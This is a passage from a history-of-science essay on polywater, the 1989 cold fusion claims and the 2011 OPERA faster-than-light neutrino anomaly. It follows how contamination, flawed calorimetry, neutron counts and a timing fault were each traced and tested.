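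Unlike Blondlot, who had refused the test with the sealed boxes, Derjaguin let outsiders examine his samples. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported in October 1970 that he had given 25 of them to another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its chemists found organic contaminants, including lipids and phospholipids, which also occur in human perspiration. This bore on his claim more directly than any American finding because the samples were his own. Derjaguin conceded that his early specimens might have contained impurities, but insisted that the strange properties remained after he had purified the water.

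Prompted by the Soviet result, Rousseau played a hard game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt, evaporated the sweat to a gummy residue and recorded its infrared spectrum, which closely resembled that of polywater. The comparison, which *Science* published in January 1971, became the best-known part of the affair. It showed that a common mixture could produce the pattern that the search through 100,000 spectra had failed to match. It did not prove that every sample contained sweat. Chaplin thinks sweat was very unlikely in the original experiments but more plausible in later samples prepared in a hurry for analysis.

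Rousseau had a better, though less famous, test. He made polywater from heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. A deuterium atom weighs twice as much, so its bond with oxygen vibrates more slowly, and an absorption band caused by that bond should drop in frequency by about a quarter. The bands did not shift as predicted, and Rousseau concluded that they did not come from water molecules. A contaminant without exchangeable hydrogen would produce the result he saw. The test needed no more material than the original spectrum and did not require detecting trace impurities.

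Another problem for the polymer theory had been in print since 1965, when Derjaguin and his colleagues reported that acetone, methanol and acetic acid also formed modified liquids in quartz capillaries. Acetone molecules cannot form hydrogen bonds with one another, so a structure like the proposed water polymer could not explain modified acetone. In 1971 the American chemists P. A. Christian and L. H. Berka exposed silica surfaces to the vapours of liquids without hydrogen bonds and again got anomalous residues. This was in effect a control experiment without water, and even Lippincott admitted that no plausible polymer structure could account for the result.

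Other groups tried cleaning the apparatus more thoroughly. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971), in *The spectra of polywater*, found that no polywater formed if they first steamed everything well. They thought its properties resembled those of carbonates and salts of simple organic acids, which could get into capillaries through handling. Robert Davis, a chemist at Purdue University who worked with Rousseau, noted that attempts to make polywater in polyethylene tubes had always failed. That was weaker evidence, because many believers thought a quartz or glass surface had to catalyse the polymer, so they too would have expected none in plastic. Steaming left the quartz surface in place, so believers had to explain why cleaning it would stop polywater from forming.

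The effect sometimes persisted after cleaning. T. F. Page and R. J. Jakobsen reported in 1971 that polywater from cleaned capillaries contained no significant silicon, boron or aluminium, and they still favoured a new form of water, stable up to about 400°C. The Canadian group heated their porous glass in acid for 15 hours and then in oxygen at about 565°C to burn off organic matter, and they used Teflon valves to keep grease out. They still got an odd liquid, but its infrared spectrum closely resembled that of a silica sol they had made for comparison. They concluded that polywater was silica leached from the glass.

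Their conclusion fitted their own liquid better than Derjaguin's. Porous glass is 96% silica and has about 100 square metres of surface per gram, so it readily supplies dissolved silica. A solid content of 0.1% seems far too low to make a liquid condense at 93% humidity. Different laboratories had probably made different solutions and given them the same name.

### Calculations on both sides

As soon as Lippincott had proposed a structure, theorists began calculating whether water molecules bonded in this way would have less energy than ordinary water, and so be stable. Using an approximate quantum-mechanical method known as CNDO/2, Leland Allen and Peter Kollman found that hexagonal rings with symmetrical bonds were stable and fitted the reported properties. They published this in early 1970, in the same volume of *Science* as Rousseau and Porto's analysis. J. R. Sabin and colleagues tried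 three more demanding methods on Lippincott's model that year, and the most sophisticated one predicted that it was unstable.

Whether calculations showed the polymer to be stable depended heavily on what it was compared with. Manning and colleagues used the CNDO/2 method to model Lippincott's ring of six water molecules and found it about 157 kilocalories more stable than six separate molecules. But those separate molecules had the same stretched bonds as the ring, with hydrogen 1.15 ångströms from oxygen, whereas the method gave the lowest energy at 1.02. The ring was about 70 kilocalories less stable than six molecules arranged as in ordinary ice, with normal bonds.

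Even the second figure did not refute polywater, because the method's developers had adjusted it to give the lowest energies at normal bond lengths, which was bound to favour ordinary water. The calculations also left out the quartz surface, which might have deformed the molecules and left them trapped in a less stable form, as carbon is in diamond. The Canadian group decided that such calculations would remain "inconclusive and misleading" until someone had shown that polywater existed. Researchers still proposed more structures, including chains, tetrahedra and a star. *Structure of "Polywater"* (1969) proposed clusters of molecules at the corners of twelve-sided figures, and its abstract described the model's features as "less unattractive" than those of several earlier models.

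Allen and Kollman withdrew their support in *Nature* in 1971, for reasons that show how much the theory had depended on the experiments. A better calculation had given symmetrical bonds much more energy than normal ones. Lippincott's group had also failed to reproduce its Raman spectrum, and Derjaguin's new measurement of the molecular weight, about 180, or ten water molecules, did not fit Allen and Kollman's model. According to Chaplin, later calculations on more powerful computers have not supported the hexagonal structure either.

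### "The most dangerous material on earth"

Derjaguin had suggested at Nottingham that polywater was more stable than ordinary water, which would mean that all water should eventually turn into it, though perhaps very slowly. In October 1969 Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, argued in a letter to *Nature* that if a little polywater escaped from a laboratory, its molecules could act as nuclei and convert ordinary water until the Earth was as dry as Venus. He called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth" and asked scientists to treat it like a deadly virus until someone had shown that it was safe. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* quotes his warning that once the nuclei had dispersed in the soil "it will be too late to do anything".

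Newspaper readers could already picture this danger from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), in which a crystal called ice-nine freezes every ocean. Stromberg began receiving letters accusing him of destroying the world.

*Nature* printed three replies within weeks, including one from the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who had told Derjaguin that polywater was the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. The main answer, which Stromberg also gave, was that if a speck of polywater could convert an ocean, one would have done so long ago. Polywater supposedly formed when water vapour met quartz in a narrow space, and the Earth is full of damp cracks in quartz rock. In 1970 the chemist Joel Hildebrand used the same fact to argue against polywater's existence, asking why any ordinary water was left if silica converted it. Richard Feynman asked why no animal had evolved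 to drink water and live on the energy released by turning it into polywater.

The long survival of the oceans was good evidence against the fear that polywater would convert ordinary water, and the argument needed no apparatus. It was strong because polywater was supposed to form easily. If the substance had formed only under laboratory conditions, the oceans' survival would have been much less reassuring. Someone might still have argued that polywater was more stable than ordinary water but converted it extremely slowly, as diamond turns into graphite. In that case, though, there would have been no emergency. Lippincott told Time that the danger was slight, though he advised people to handle the liquid with care until they knew more.

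Donahoe's warning does not seem to have slowed the research, which grew quickly over the following year. The warning applied only if polywater was real, so it no longer mattered once analyses showed that the liquid was a dirty solution. Critics had already refuted the warning by argument, when most of them still did not know what was in the tubes. Looking back, Manning and colleagues called the letter a "science-fiction" story. That seems unfair to Donahoe, who had reasoned logically from a property that Derjaguin, a leading expert, had claimed for the liquid.

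### The end of the literature

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater:

| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1962–1965 | 9 |
| 1966 | 8 |
| 1967 | 18 |
| 1968 | 20 |
| 1969 | 55 |
| 1970 | 132 |
| 1971 | 129 |
| 1972 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 |
| 1974 | 5 |

Three-quarters of these publications date from 1970, the year Rousseau and Porto reported the contamination, or later. The count reflects interest in polywater, not belief in it. Most of the articles that appeared in the months up to November 1971 were critical, according to Manning and colleagues, and much of the later argument was over which impurity was to blame. Pethica, whose laboratory had been the first in the West to take polywater seriously, announced early in 1971 that it was probably a contaminated solution. Lippincott and Stromberg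 published their own analysis within months of the sweat paper, and they also found contaminants.

Derjaguin held out for another two years before he and N. V. Churaev abandoned the polymer explanation in *Nature* on 17 August 1973. His group had examined its material with an electron probe, which fires a beam of electrons at a sample and identifies the elements from the X-rays the sample emits. According to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973), they found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest samples. Penny adds that the mixture of impurities varied with the method of preparation but always included silicon.

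Derjaguin conceded more than three years after Rousseau and Porto's paper. He had never accepted that results from other people's samples applied to his own, and few people outside the Soviet Union had been able to analyse his. He was persuaded when his own colleagues used an instrument that could find impurities in a speck of his material. Rousseau later cited the affair as a case of what Langmuir called pathological science, but Derjaguin, unlike Blondlot, eventually published the result that refuted his claim.

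He had been partly right about the quartz. It is not soluble enough to supply all the silica in the samples, and in 1981 Felix Franks, who wrote the standard history, still listed the source of the rest as an unanswered question. Penny suspects that the subject's bad reputation delayed the answer. Chaplin thinks it also kept young scientists away from research on the structure of water for some years.

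## Cold fusion in 1989

Polywater lasted for years because few chemists could analyse it. Physicists could test part of the cold fusion claim on the day they heard it, because Fleischmann and Pons had announced both that their cell gave off more heat than electricity and chemistry could explain, and that it gave off neutrons and tritium, which are products of nuclear fusion. Small amounts of heat are hard to measure well, but neutrons are much easier to check, and physicists needed only a pocket calculator to show that the two claims were inconsistent.

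### The cell and the announcement

In the Utah cell, a palladium rod 10 cm long and 1 to 4 mm thick stood in heavy water inside a cage of platinum wire. Dissolved lithium deuteroxide made the water conduct electricity. A current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, which collected at the palladium. Palladium absorbs hydrogen and deuterium until it holds seven or eight of their atoms for every ten of its own.

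Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, estimated that compressing deuterium gas to match the effect of the current would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres. They reasoned that nuclei under such compression must often collide and might sometimes fuse. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel later pointed out that deuterium atoms in palladium are about 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as the two atoms in a molecule of deuterium gas. Even in the gas, fusion is so rare that, by the panel's figures, a solar mass of it would produce about one fusion a year.

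Fleischmann and Pons told Congress that they had spent about $100,000 of their own money over five years. They went public in a hurry because Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was about to report neutrons, but no heat, from a similar cell. According to AIP's *Fusion in a Flask*, the two groups had agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. But Fleischmann and Pons had already sent a paper to an electrochemistry journal, and the University of Utah held a press conference on 23 March, the day before the agreed date. When the editor of *Nature* asked them for more details, they said they were too busy and withdrew the version they had sent him. For the first week, most scientists knew of the experiment only from newspapers, television and rumour.

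In their paper, Fleischmann and Pons reported more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre of palladium, for over 120 hours. They found it "inconceivable that this could be due to anything but nuclear processes". In an earlier run with a palladium cube, part of the metal had melted and part had vaporised, wrecking the cell and some of the fume cupboard. As evidence of nuclear reactions, they reported neutrons, the gamma rays produced when water absorbs neutrons, and a slow build-up of tritium.

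### How to measure the heat

The Utah method of calorimetry, or heat measurement, treated the cell as a leaky Thermos flask in a water bath at a constant temperature. The warmer the cell is than the bath, the faster it loses heat, so the steady temperature difference shows how much heat the cell is producing. The experimenter first calibrates the cell with an electric heater of known power. In Caltech's calorimeter, for example, one watt kept the cell about 14°C above the bath. If such a cell settles at that temperature while electricity supplies only 0.9 watts of heat, the other 0.1 watts is excess.

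The hard part is knowing how much of the electricity becomes heat, because some of the energy splits the water and escapes with the deuterium and oxygen gas. This loss is about 1.54 volts times the current. A rod 4 mm thick at one of the Utah settings drew about 0.8 amps, so 1.24 watts should have left with the gas. Fleischmann and Pons subtracted this from the input and reported 1.75 watts of excess heat. But if the deuterium and oxygen recombined inside the cell, they would have released up to 1.24 watts as heat, which would have been counted as part of the excess.

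Fleischmann and Pons had checked for this by tracking the heavy water they added to replace what the current had split, and the amount matched full escape of the gases. Still, in most experiments that other groups reported, the claimed excess was smaller than the correction, so a modest error in the correction could produce it. Closed cells, in which a catalyst recombines all the gas, do not need the correction, and the panel found that most experimenters who used them saw no excess heat.

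The most impressive Utah figures were partly extrapolations. Newspapers reported that the cell gave out four times the energy put in, but that figure assumed a cell that Fleischmann and Pons had not built, running at 0.5 volts with a different reaction at the platinum electrode. Nathan Lewis, a Caltech chemist, thought this voltage was about six times too low. Measured against all the electricity supplied, the excess in the rod experiments was never above 53%. The largest heat output in the paper, 26.8 watts, was based on a cell that had a 1.25 cm rod and produced about 3.4 watts. Fleischmann and Pons had multiplied the result by eight to represent a 10 cm rod, as they said in a footnote to the table.

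A 53% excess of heat would still have been extraordinary if real. But to check it, an electrochemist had to measure the voltage, current, temperature, stirring and gas loss correctly for weeks, and a small mistake in any of them could produce or hide the effect.

### The neutron calculation

Two deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two ways, about equally often. One makes helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 MeV of energy. The other makes tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV. (One MeV, a million electronvolts, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules.) The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so:

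reactions per second for one watt = 1 / (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

Half of these reactions make a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat is accompanied by about 850 billion neutrons a second. An unshielded person standing a metre away would receive a fatal dose within a few hours. The rod with 1.75 watts of excess heat should have emitted about 1.5 trillion neutrons a second.

Fleischmann and Pons reported 40,000 neutrons a second from a rod of that size at that current, nearly 40 million times too few to account for the heat. At their highest heat output, around 10 watts per cubic centimetre, the neutron count was too low by a factor of about a billion. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989), Caltech's own account of its experiments, records that Charles Barnes, a nuclear physicist there, was disappointed when the first Caltech cell showed no neutrons, then relieved, because nobody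 had taken adequate precautions against a large burst of them. He also noted that Pons and Fleischmann had survived their own experiments.

The two chemists had done the same calculation in their paper. They concluded that ordinary deuterium fusion accounted for only a small part of the reactions and that an unknown nuclear process produced nearly all the heat. The calculation therefore refutes the simplest version of the claim, in which the heat comes from known fusion reactions, but it doesn't show that there was no heat.

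The unknown process required deuterium to fuse at room temperature and to do so without producing the usual neutrons and tritium. The panel called these claims separate and equally surprising. Some Utah chemists proposed that the nuclei formed ordinary helium, helium-4, and passed the energy to the metal as heat. In known physics this reaction is about ten million times rarer than the ones that produce neutrons and tritium, and it gives off a powerful gamma ray. The reaction would have produced about 260 billion helium atoms a second for each watt of heat. By November several groups had examined electrodes for helium, and none had reported any.

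### The main tests

Caltech's effort began the day after the press conference, when two of Lewis's postdocs bought a $60 bottle of heavy water and guessed the rest of the recipe from the *Los Angeles Times*. They used perchloric acid, but Utah had used lithium deuteroxide. Lewis then began working with Barnes, whose laboratory had a detector for the rare fusion reactions that happen inside stars. The detector was about 100,000 times more sensitive to neutrons than Utah's.

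The group received a faxed copy of the Utah paper around the end of March. They then ran cells with the right solution, rod thickness, current and pre-treatment for more than 450 hours. They monitored some cells for neutrons and gamma rays and measured heat in identical ones, and found neither radiation nor excess heat. When a false rumour spread on 19 April that the palladium had to be cast, they borrowed a geologist's furnace and had cast electrodes by the next morning.

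Lewis and his colleague Gordon Miskelly also investigated how a Utah cell might give a false reading of excess heat. They had a glassblower copy one from press photographs, using Pons's finger for scale, and put thermometers at several points inside. Although gas bubbled furiously through the liquid, the temperature varied from place to place, so a single thermometer in a warm spot would have shown excess heat that was not there. This showed how the mistake could happen, but nobody at Caltech could tell where the hot spots had been in Pons's own cells.

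At MIT, Richard Petrasso, Ronald Parker and their colleagues tested the nuclear claim using the published graph. Hydrogen emits a 2.22 MeV gamma ray when it captures a neutron, and Fleischmann and Pons had offered a peak near that energy as proof of neutrons. The MIT group put a neutron source in water and recorded a real peak for comparison. According to AIP's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, the published peak had the wrong shape and intensity. Fleischmann and Pons's own errata had already reduced the graph's scale from 25,000 counts to 1,000. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1989), the MIT paper on the whole investigation, says that Fleischmann retracted the gamma-ray result. He and Pons then reasserted it with the peak moved to 2.5 MeV, where no known nuclear process accounted for it.

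This check depended very little on the missing recipe, because neutrons captured in water give off the same gamma rays in any laboratory, whatever was happening in the palladium.

MIT also ran its own cells in two phases. The first, within days of the announcement, used several palladium rods and fairly crude instruments. The group expected at least 1.1 watts of excess heat from the thicker rods and would have noticed 0.3 watts. Its neutron detector could have picked up as few as 19 neutrons a second from the nearest cell, compared with the 26,000 expected from the Utah figures. The second phase compared one heavy-water cell with one ordinary-water cell for ten days. The group found no excess heat or fusion products in either phase.

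At Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory, David Williams's team ran one of the broader heat tests in the panel's tables. They operated 11 heavy-water cells for up to 33 days, using palladium rods, castings, beads and ribbons at current densities of 20 to 530 milliamps per square centimetre. They also ran 14 control cells, which used ordinary water or platinum cathodes. They found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays.

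Moshe Gai of Yale and Kelvin Lynn of Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for neutrons to test Jones's much weaker claim, copying his cells as closely as they could. They threw out any count that coincided with a cosmic ray, which left a background of 1.4 counts an hour. They concluded that any fusion was at least ten times rarer than Jones had reported. Their limit was about 100,000 times below the rate that the original Utah neutron figure implied, though the Utah cells were of a different kind.

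The most direct nuclear test took place in Pons's own laboratory. Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues (1990), in *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons*, looked for radiation from the Pons and Fleischmann cells themselves. Each cell was surrounded by several inches of water, enough to slow most of the neutrons it emitted, and the water would have given off gamma rays as it captured them. They detected no emissions and reported upper limits. The test would have been stronger if everyone had agreed that a cell was producing excess heat during the measurements, but that was hard to arrange. The Energy Department panel visited six laboratories, including the one at Utah, and never saw a working cell that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time.

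### Confirmations that did not last

Positive reports appeared within weeks from Georgia Tech, Texas A&M, Stanford, India, Hungary, Brazil and the Soviet Union. A group could announce success after a single rise in a counter reading, while a group that saw nothing had to run its cells for weeks before it could say so with any confidence. Steve Kellogg, one of Barnes's colleagues, also blamed pressure from administrators who wanted their people to do something newsworthy.

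The Georgia Tech team withdrew its neutron claim after finding that changes in the detector's temperature caused false readings. An MIT theorist withdrew a paper on how the metal might absorb the energy of helium formation. At the Electrochemical Society's meeting in Los Angeles in early May, Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements, although they stood by their heat measurements.

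Lewis and Barnes spent hours on the telephone going through other groups' experiments with them, and found several faults of this kind. The helium in some samples matched the amount in laboratory air. The German chemists Friedrich Paneth and Kurt Peters had made the same mistake in the 1920s. They reported that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, then traced the helium to the air. Traces of the cell's solution could make a tritium counter give false readings. Electrolysis also removes deuterium from the liquid slightly faster than tritium, so the tritium already in the heavy water becomes more concentrated without any fusion.

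Some claims survived these checks. Two groups at Texas A&M, one at Stanford and one at Minnesota continued to report excess heat of 2% to 30%, and saw none in control cells with ordinary water or platinum. Wolf (1989), also at Texas A&M, reported 50 neutrons a minute in three of about 200 experiments on 25 cells, all three with the same palladium cathode. Even if those neutrons were real, they could not explain measurable heat.

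| Source | Neutrons per second |
|---|---|
| One watt of ordinary deuterium fusion | 850,000,000,000 |
| Fleischmann and Pons, 4 mm rod (later withdrawn) | 40,000 |
| Smallest rate MIT could detect, nearest cell, first phase | 19 |
| Wolf, one cathode | about 0.8 |
| Jones, average cell | 0.06 |

### Baltimore, 1 May

On 26 April Pons and Fleischmann appeared before a committee of the House of Representatives, and the president of the University of Utah asked for at least $25 million towards a cold fusion institute. Lewis watched all six hours of the hearing on tape. He and his Caltech colleagues had meant to publish in a journal first, but they decided to present their results the following week at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore.

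The evening session on 1 May opened with invited talks. Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist, went through the theoretical problems and ended by blaming "the incompetence and perhaps the delusions" of the two chemists (Anderson, *The Tempest In A Test Tube*). Lewis then used results his group had faxed to his hotel that day to explain to an audience of mostly physicists how the heat measurements could go wrong. About half the audience left after his talk. Most of the speakers who followed had looked for cold fusion and seen nothing. *Time*, *Newsweek* and *Business Week* all had cold fusion on their covers that day, but by midnight the television news was leading with the sceptics.

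The Baltimore meeting was the turning point, though work continued. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist and vice provost, later wrote that cold fusion ended for practical purposes that evening. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) find this account too centred on Caltech. They point to an October workshop, which the electricity industry's research institute and the National Science Foundation sponsored, where sceptics and supporters still examined the data together. Both views can be right, since Baltimore changed the majority's expectations months before the last serious meeting. On 8 June, Argonne National Laboratory (1989) told the Energy Department's panel that it had greatly reduced its effort and was mainly finishing some heat and neutron measurements.

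### What the checks cost

An Energy Department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that attempts to repeat the Utah work had cost the department's laboratories roughly $1 million a month over a period of three to four months. According to AIP, the panel worked from estimates of $30 million spent in the United States and $40 million worldwide. By these figures, the department's laboratories accounted for little more than a tenth of the American total.

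The tests mainly required people's time and equipment that the laboratories already had, and materials were a small part of the expense. Caltech paid $120 for an 18-inch palladium rod, after the price had risen while a postdoc was driving to collect it. At its peak, the Caltech effort involved about 20 people, and it took a neutron detector away from astrophysics research for months. MIT's team of nearly 40 began each day by reviewing the rumours.

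The $30 million spent on the cold fusion claim was a little more than the minimum Utah had asked Congress for, and far less than the $10 billion or so that governments had spent on conventional fusion over thirty years. It was probably worth spending, because the claim would have transformed the energy supply if true. But much of it went on overlapping work, because dozens of groups were guessing at the same missing details. Sending a few experienced groups to Utah early on, with their own instruments, would have cost very little by comparison.

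### Were these replications?

Messinger and his co-authors, some of whom work on the possibility of such nuclear reactions, argue that almost none of the experiments between March and October 1989 were replications. They say a replication needs a complete and reliable protocol and the same key conditions as the original. The Utah paper's instructions for preparing the palladium, loading it with deuterium, and building and calibrating the cell were incomplete or unclear. When groups that had improvised their own versions found nothing, other scientists counted those results against the original claim.

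This is a fair description of the first two weeks. Caltech's early cells had the wrong solution and wires that were too thin, so their results should not count against Fleischmann and Pons. But the missing protocol matters far more for the heat claim than for the neutron claim.

The neutron claim could be tested without copying the cell. The calculation used the claimants' own figures, the gamma-ray check used their graph, and Salamon's group monitored their cells. The chemists themselves gave up the neutron measurements in May. Even a perfect protocol published the next day would not have corrected the graph or accounted for the missing neutrons. At most, a different recipe might have produced heat by some process that made hardly any neutrons, which is a separate claim.

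The objection is much stronger for the heat measurements. Messinger and his colleagues cite Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who reports that in 1989 Fleischmann and Pons said they found excess heat in only 10 to 20% of their cathodes, whereas the well-known MIT test used just one. If that rate was right, a single cathode would probably have shown no excess heat even if the effect was real, as in the earlier example of an erratic effect. The count of one excludes the rods in MIT's first phase, but the cruder instruments used in that phase would have detected the effect only in the thicker rods.

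MIT's better experiment was also less sensitive than it sounds. Its rod was 1 mm thick, and the Utah results for rods of that size at a similar current suggest an excess of about 0.07 watts. That is less than twice the smallest excess the calorimeter could detect, about 0.04 watts.

Krivit's *Analysis of 1989 Experiments That Allegedly Disproved "Cold Fusion"* collects re-analyses of the Caltech, MIT and Harwell heat measurements, nearly all by people sympathetic to cold fusion. Mitchell Swartz argued that MIT had shifted its published heavy-water curve relative to an unpublished version, hiding a small amount of excess heat. Albagli and colleagues, who made the MIT measurements, wrote that they could correct for a steady drift in heater power as the liquid level fell. Such a correction would also remove a small, steady source of heat, so the published curve cannot rule one out.

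The Caltech dispute illustrates the experimenter's regress. In one series of runs the cell warmed by 15.9°C per watt of input, up from 14.0°C earlier. Lewis's group took this as a change in the rate at which the cell lost heat, and recalibrated. The chemist Melvin Miles, who himself reported no excess heat in 1989 but later changed his mind, took it as excess heat of about 13%. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the cell's heat loss had changed, but the only evidence in the dispute was the temperature that both sides were trying to explain.

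The objection has limits even for the heat. Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat for every rod in their table, at all three currents, and mentioned no failed rods. Anyone who read the paper in April had good reason to expect the effect in a carefully made cell. Failures to find it were therefore strong evidence against the claim as published, and became much weaker evidence only when the claim was narrowed to a minority of cathodes.

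The panel's tables allow a rough test of the weaker version. Eight independent groups reported how many heavy-water cells they ran, about 63 in total, and five of these cells, in two laboratories, showed excess heat. If one cathode in ten works, there should have been about six successes. If the effect is imaginary and 5% of cells give a false positive, as in the earlier example, there should have been about three. Five successes are only about 1.4 times likelier under the first assumption, which is too small a difference to decide between them. But if one cathode in five works, there should have been nearly thirteen successes, and the observed five are about 20 times likelier if the effect is imaginary. The cells were not independent, so these odds are only approximate.

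The groups in Texas, Stanford and Minnesota that reported success were also working without the protocol, so by the strict standard their results were not replications either. They used palladium from several suppliers and a wide range of currents, some lower than those in cells that produced nothing, which makes it harder to believe that the groups that found nothing had missed a delicate recipe.

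Exchanging cells and materials was a better way to deal with the missing protocol, and some groups did so. Caltech found no excess heat in cells made with palladium from Texas A&M, where a group had reported excess heat from the same material. The panel found that when groups that had reported excess heat sent complete cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually could not confirm the heat. The panel also heard of sudden bursts of heat in a few cells that were too large to be calibration errors, and it could not explain them. It recommended that any further heat experiments use closed cells, exchanged materials and fusion detectors running on the same cell as the calorimeter.

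## The faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011

The OPERA team did much of what critics of cold fusion had wanted from Fleischmann and Pons. It checked its result for about six months before announcing it, published its method in detail and asked other physicists to look for a mistake. The team itself found the mistake nearly five months later, in the connection of an optical cable whose delay it had last measured in 2007.

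### Timing a beam through rock

Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so a beam of them can cross the 730 km of rock between CERN and the OPERA detector, which stood in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy. CERN made the beam by firing protons at a graphite target, which produced other particles that decayed into neutrinos in flight. Physicists had built OPERA to see whether neutrinos change from one type to another on the way, but the team realised that it could also measure their speed. Relativity predicts that neutrinos of this energy lag behind light by less than one part in 10¹⁹, so any difference that OPERA could detect would have contradicted the theory.

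The distance was easier to measure than the travel time. Surveyors used GPS to locate CERN and both ends of the road tunnel through the mountain, then carried the position down the tunnel to the detector with ordinary surveying methods. Adam and colleagues gave the path as 731,278 m, with an uncertainty of 20 cm. Light covers that distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. To account for a lead of 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the survey would have had to be wrong by 18 m.

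Timing was harder because the neutrinos started in one country and were detected in another. The GPS receivers already at the two laboratories were accurate only to about 100 ns. In 2008 the team installed a better receiver and a caesium atomic clock at each end. It linked the clocks to within about 2 ns by comparing signals only from satellites in view of both receivers at the same moment. The Gran Sasso receiver was above ground, and its time signal reached the detector through an 8.3 km optical fibre and a series of electronic devices. The team measured and corrected for each delay. The largest was the fibre's, at 40,996 ns.

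Nobody could tell which proton had led to a given neutrino. CERN sent protons in pulses 10,500 ns long, about 170 times the lead over light that OPERA later reported. An instrument at CERN recorded how the number of protons rose and fell during each pulse. The OPERA team added up the records of all the pulses that had led to a detected neutrino to get the expected pattern of departure times. It then shifted this pattern in time until it best matched the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos.

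### A lead of six sigma

The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 ns too early. Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011) gives the team's statistical uncertainty as 6.9 ns and its systematic uncertainty as 7.4 ns. Together these come to about 10 ns, so the lead was six times its uncertainty, or six sigma, and particle physicists normally claim a discovery at five. Random scatter would produce a six-sigma lead about once in a billion attempts.

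The team called the result an anomaly and did not claim a discovery. It promised to keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects" and declined to offer any theoretical interpretation. A CERN spokesman, James Gillies, said the team was inviting other physicists to scrutinise the work and, ideally, to repeat the measurement elsewhere.

At six sigma, the result was unlikely to be due to chance, but the systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns covered only the errors the team had thought of. The team had given the fibre's delay an uncertainty of 1 ns, when the value was wrong by 73 ns. With an unlimited number of neutrinos, the same false early arrival would have had a significance of about eight sigma.

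Splitting the data did not reveal the error either. The team found no significant differences between day and night, summer and spring or autumn, strong and weak pulses, or one year and another. Such comparisons can catch an intermittent fault, but this one was present throughout. The team also ran its main analysis blind, using old and incomplete values for the delays so that nobody could steer the result towards or away from the speed of light. Blinding would have ended the N-ray affair quickly, but it could not help here because the error came from a delay whose true value differed from the one used in the final result, not from anyone's expectations.

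### What shorter pulses ruled out

Outside physicists worried most about the satellite link used to synchronise the clocks and the shape of the proton pulse. The German national metrology institute had already tested the link in 2011 by carrying a portable timing device to both laboratories, and found an offset of only 2.3 ns. The pulse was a more serious concern because the analysis assumed that neutrinos left the target in the same pattern as the protons hit it. If the graphite target heated up during a pulse and yielded fewer neutrinos towards the end, the arrivals would bunch towards the front, and the neutrinos would appear to arrive earlier than they really had.

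From 22 October to 6 November 2011, CERN sent protons in bunches only 3 ns long, 524 ns apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its bunch and time it directly. The 20 neutrinos OPERA kept from this run arrived on average about 62 ns earlier than light would have. Because their departure times were known much more precisely, the statistical uncertainty was 3.7 ns, about half that of the main analysis, which used 15,223 neutrinos.

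The run removed the worry about pulse shape, but the survey and the rest of the timing chain were the same as before. Anyone who had thought the pulse shape was the most likely source of error had good reason to take OPERA's claim more seriously in November than in September. The team's revised main figure was 57.8 ns, or 6.2 sigma.

### A supernova and a missing glow

Other physicists could check the claim without timing neutrinos themselves. In February 1987, detectors in several countries had picked up a burst of neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by about one part in 40,000. At that speed, the supernova's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light, but they arrived only hours before it. That lead was expected, because neutrinos escape from a collapsing star almost at once, while the light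 emerges only when the explosion reaches the surface.

This check left open the possibility that the excess speed grows with energy, because the supernova's neutrinos had energies of around 10 MeV and OPERA's averaged 17 GeV, well over a thousand times higher. But the excess would have had to grow more than ten-thousandfold between those energies, and OPERA found no dependence on energy within its own range.

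A week after the announcement, two physicists at Boston University closed much of the gap. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, started from the fact that a charged particle moving through glass or water faster than light does in that material gives off a glow, known as Cherenkov radiation. A neutrino has no charge, but it feels the weak nuclear force, so one that outran light in empty space should radiate too, mostly by shedding pairs of electrons and positrons. Each pair would take about three-quarters of the neutrino's energy. The rate rises steeply with energy, so after the trip from CERN a neutrino that began with energy E₀ would have an energy E given by:

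1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/(12.5 GeV)⁵

A neutrino that started with 5 GeV would lose almost no energy, while one that started with 17.5 GeV would arrive with about 12.1 GeV and one that started with 50 GeV would arrive with 12.5 GeV. Almost no neutrinos should have reached Italy with more than 12.5 GeV, but OPERA had detected many.

ICARUS, a tank holding 760 tonnes of liquid argon in the same underground laboratory, received the same beam. Its team had data from 2010 and 2011 in which to look for the missing energy. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, replaced the smooth formula with a simulation of individual neutrinos, because a neutrino would lose its energy in a few large steps. Their paper compared what ICARUS had recorded with the two predictions:

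| Events in ICARUS | Observed | Expected at light speed | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino collisions that produced a muon | 308 | 315 | 98 |
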